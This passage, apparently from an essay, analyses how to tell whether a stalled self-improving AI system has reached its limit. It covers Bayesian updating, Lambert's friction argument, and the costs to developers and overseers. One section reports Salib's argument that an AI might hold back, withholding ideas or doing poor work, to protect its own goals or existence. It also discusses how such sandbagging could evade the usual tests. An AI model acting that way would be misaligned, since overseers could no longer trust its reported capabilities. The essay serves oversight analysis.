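|---|---|
| Software | 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | 10^6 times |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 10^5 times |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | a further 10^9 times |

The software estimate starts from the human brain. Davidson and colleagues put the computing in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations. Before GPT-6 existed, they projected that training it would take 10^29, or 100,000 times as many. The brain isn't the best possible learner, since people spend little of their time studying and evolution designed the brain blindly, so they multiplied this gap by another 10^4 to 10^12. That gives a range of 10^9 to 10^17, and they used the middle. They describe the work as a rough research note.

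Even an exact figure for the physical ceiling would be little help in predicting when progress will stop. A ceiling 10^13 times above the starting level is about 43 doublings away. In Eth and Davidson's model, with a first doubling of one month, a system would complete all 43 in under three months if *r* stayed at 3, but would need about 85,000 years if *r* stayed at 0.7. A system that stalled after ten doublings would still be a factor of about ten billion below the ceiling.

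The ceiling also applies to every possible design, including those that no existing system could find. Yampolskiy argues that physical limits may be too distant to affect what people observe. That removes one objection to an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that a system can get close to the ceiling. Effective compute doesn't measure ability directly, either. Ord points out that unlimited computing power might not help current kinds of AI in fields where there is no clear way to rate the output.

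### How much a stall should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem shows how far a stall should raise the probability that a system has reached its limit. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 20% chance beforehand. A system at its limit is certain to stall, and a system below its limit has a 50% chance of stalling anyway. The probability after a stall is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

Out of 100 such systems, 20 would stall at the limit and 40 would stall below it. A stall is therefore some evidence that a system has reached its limit, but a stalled system is still twice as likely to be below its limit as at it.

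The result depends heavily on how often systems stall below their limits.

| Chance of a stall below the limit | Probability of a limit after a stall |
|---|---|
| 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 5% | 83% |

Restarted agents have often found improvements that their predecessors missed, which suggests that the upper rows are more realistic for current systems. Forecasters would have to judge whether this also holds for a whole research programme, where many people and models are searching for improvements.

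Another month of the same search adds little to this evidence, but a different search adds more. Suppose a restart with a new method finds a gain 60% of the time when one exists. A success reduces the probability of a limit to zero, while one failure raises it from 33% to 56%. If the restarts don't all tend to miss the same gains, a second failure raises it to 76% and a third to 89%.

### Lambert's case for growing friction

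The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects progress to be slower than the most dramatic forecasts predict, but he doesn't expect it to reach a limit. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development. But he argues that friction will grow as companies add more agents and computing power, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

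Lambert's first source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can improve one test score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. He thinks the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. He compares the present excitement with earlier hopes for automated machine learning, which he says never changed his job.

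The next is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. They tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to supervise them. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a job gets when several workers share part of it:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If agents can do 90% of a job in parallel, ten agents make the job 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before.

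Lambert also expects organisations to slow self-improvement, because people will continue to decide which projects get expensive computing time. He doubts that companies will hand billions of dollars of it to AI systems working alone.

Others expect the number of workers to matter more. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the effective workforces of leading AI companies will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. This prediction doesn't answer Lambert, who agrees that companies will have many agents but doubts that they can use them all on one problem.

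A better reply is that *p* may not stay fixed. If AI systems learned to choose experiments and combine results as well as the best researchers, the share of work that had to wait for people would shrink. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Eth and Davidson also expect AI systems doing research to coordinate more easily than people, since a company can copy a system that has already formed a plan. Lambert's forecast is stronger for the next few years, while people still make most of the important decisions, than for a period when AI systems make them.

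Available measurements don't yet settle the matter. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The figure measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast the work goes. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumption, AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed.

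Forecasters can also disagree about what the measurements should show. A note by two economists, published by METR (2026), attributes much of the confusion in this debate to conflicting definitions. Steady progress would confirm recursive self-improvement if the term means only that AI helps to build better AI, but would count as a failure if the term requires acceleration. The tests may also stop registering progress before progress itself stops, as METR's time-horizon measurements do above 16 hours.

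### A system that declines to improve itself

An outside observer also has to consider that a stalled system could improve but is holding back. Chalmers allowed for this too, since a system might be able to build a better successor without being motivated to do so. The legal scholar Peter Salib develops the idea in detail in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a more capable successor could threaten the original AI for the same reasons that advanced AI could threaten people.

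In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new system starts to dismantle the original's hardware for its metal, and the original can't stop it. Giving both systems the same goal may not help, because they would still compete if each got credit only for the paper clips it made itself. To build a successor safely, the original would have to make the successor's goals match its own, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

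Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, and preventing that danger. A system that had the first two abilities but not the third would have reason to delay improving itself. He thinks this order is likely because human-level intelligence has been enough to recognise the danger but not to prevent it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

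Today people decide whether to train a successor, so a reluctant system could at most withhold good ideas or do poor work. Salib's reasoning also requires a system that acts to protect its own goals or existence over long periods. A system that only carried out assigned tasks would not have that reason to hold back. Salib argues from incentives and does not estimate how often this would happen.

Even a small probability that the system is holding back matters, because the usual tests can miss it. Suppose an observer initially assigns a 20% chance that the system is at its limit, 70% that better versions exist and it is trying to find them, and 10% that they exist and it is holding back. Assume that a system holding back always stalls and never finds anything when restarted. The other probabilities are the same as before.

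| Explanation | Before the stall | After the stall | After three failed restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its limit | 20% | 31% | 62% |
| Below its limit and trying | 70% | 54% | 7% |
| Below its limit and holding back | 10% | 15% | 31% |

The failed restarts make an honest but unsuccessful search unlikely, and the probability of reluctance triples from its starting value. But they don't help distinguish reluctance from a limit. To do that, the observer would have to give the search to someone else, such as human researchers or an unrelated model. If they found an improvement, the system had not been at its limit, but the observer would still have to work out whether the system had withheld the improvement or missed it.

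### The cost of each mistake

A developer who declares a limit too early misses any remaining improvements. One who keeps searching at the limit wastes money and computing time, and may make the system worse by accepting changes that score well only by luck or by exploiting the test.

A mistake has different consequences for the people who oversee the system, such as a company's safety staff or a government regulator. If they wrongly conclude that the system has reached its limit, they may relax their monitoring just before it improves suddenly. If they keep monitoring a system that has reached its limit, they lose only what they spend on monitoring.

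The same evidence of a limit can be strong enough to justify ending the search for improvements but far too weak to justify ending monitoring. Suppose another year of searching costs $2 million and an improvement would be worth $10 million to the developer. Searching is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 20%. Suppose monitoring also costs $2 million a year, and an unmonitored improvement would cause $500 million of damage. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the chance of an improvement is above 0.4%. If the chance is 5%, the developer should stop searching, but the overseers should keep monitoring.

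Overseers also can't rely on the recent pace of progress to warn them that a stall is about to end. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit to a maximum pace of software progress, for example five times the recent rate, and extrapolate from current trends to see whether they are approaching it. During a stall the trend is flat, so extrapolating from it wouldn't predict a sudden resumption of progress. Overseers would do better to retest the system whenever something important changes, such as its model, tools, computing budget or the instructions that guide its search.

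Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Those figures would help overseers decide how often to test a stalled system. If an improvement requires a new two-month training run, overseers have at least two months to prepare. If it only requires changing the harness, it could arrive overnight.
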